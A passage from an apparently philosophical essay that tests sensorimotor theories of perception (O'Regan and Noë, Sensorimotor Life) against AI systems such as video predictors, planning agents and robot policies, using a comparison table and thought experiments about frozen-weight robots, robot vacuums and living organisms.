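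| Video predictor | No: has never controlled its input | No: no bodiliness | No: loses nothing by a wrong prediction | No: doesn't engage with its surroundings | Partly: film reveals invariants, but the model can't look around |
| Steered generator | No: the user explores and it supplies the views | No: no senses of its own | No: serves the user's purposes | No: acts as the user's surroundings | No: its frames don't come from a real place |
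| Planning agent | Partly: uses mastery, but from a fixed viewpoint | No: no access to what it is doing | No: a person supplies the goal | Open: engages, but for its designers' ends | Partly: sees its arm move, but never changes its viewpoint |
| Robot policy | Largely: both kinds of law guide its arm; awareness would need a planner | Not on present evidence: no sign of the wider access | No: its frozen skills don't depend on use | Open: engages, but for its designers' ends | Largely: its moving camera reveals invariants that can guide a reach |

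### Mastery, purposes and life

These disagreements arise partly from whether a perceiver must exercise mastery or only possess it. The 2001 paper requires exercise, but in the reply to critics, a paralysed person counts as seeing because she once had some control over her input. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a robot policy with frozen weights. One controls a robot for a year, the other is never used, and both then receive the same stored film. By the reply's reasoning, only the first could see the film, because only the first has ever controlled its input. That is hard to believe, since the two copies are identical.

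A defender should say that past control matters because of what the perceiver learned from it. That would favour policies that learned from their own practice over those that only copied people. But the defender would then have to explain why the same skill shouldn't count if it was learned from someone else's movements.

The versions also differ on whose purposes count. The 2001 paper accepts a purpose that engineers gave the missile, whereas Noë and *Sensorimotor Life* require purposes that belong to the perceiver. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low is a borderline case. Its movements keep it running, as a bacterium's do, but a starved bacterium falls apart, while the vacuum cleaner stops and works again once someone charges it. This difference is a good reason to say that the bacterium has more at stake, but a weaker reason to say that the vacuum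 cleaner can't perceive a chair leg it steers round.

The requirement that a perceiver be alive is the hardest of the three to test. The flies, kittens, chicks and people in the experiments were all alive, so comparing active with passive subjects can't show whether being alive matters. Machines could provide that comparison, but if life is part of the definition of perceiving, no machine would count as perceiving, however well it performed.

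O'Regan draws the opposite lesson from biology. Biologists gave up looking for a vital spirit and explained life by how organisms interact with their environments, and he wants to explain feeling the same way. He suspects people resist this because they fear losing their last claim to be different from machines. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't answer Noë, who isn't looking for a vital spirit either. The biological versions would need to be more precise to cover a robot that repaired itself, found its own energy and lost the skills it neglected. *Sensorimotor Life* defines agency by a pattern of activity that such a robot might have, while Noë would have to say whether the robot was close enough to being an organism.
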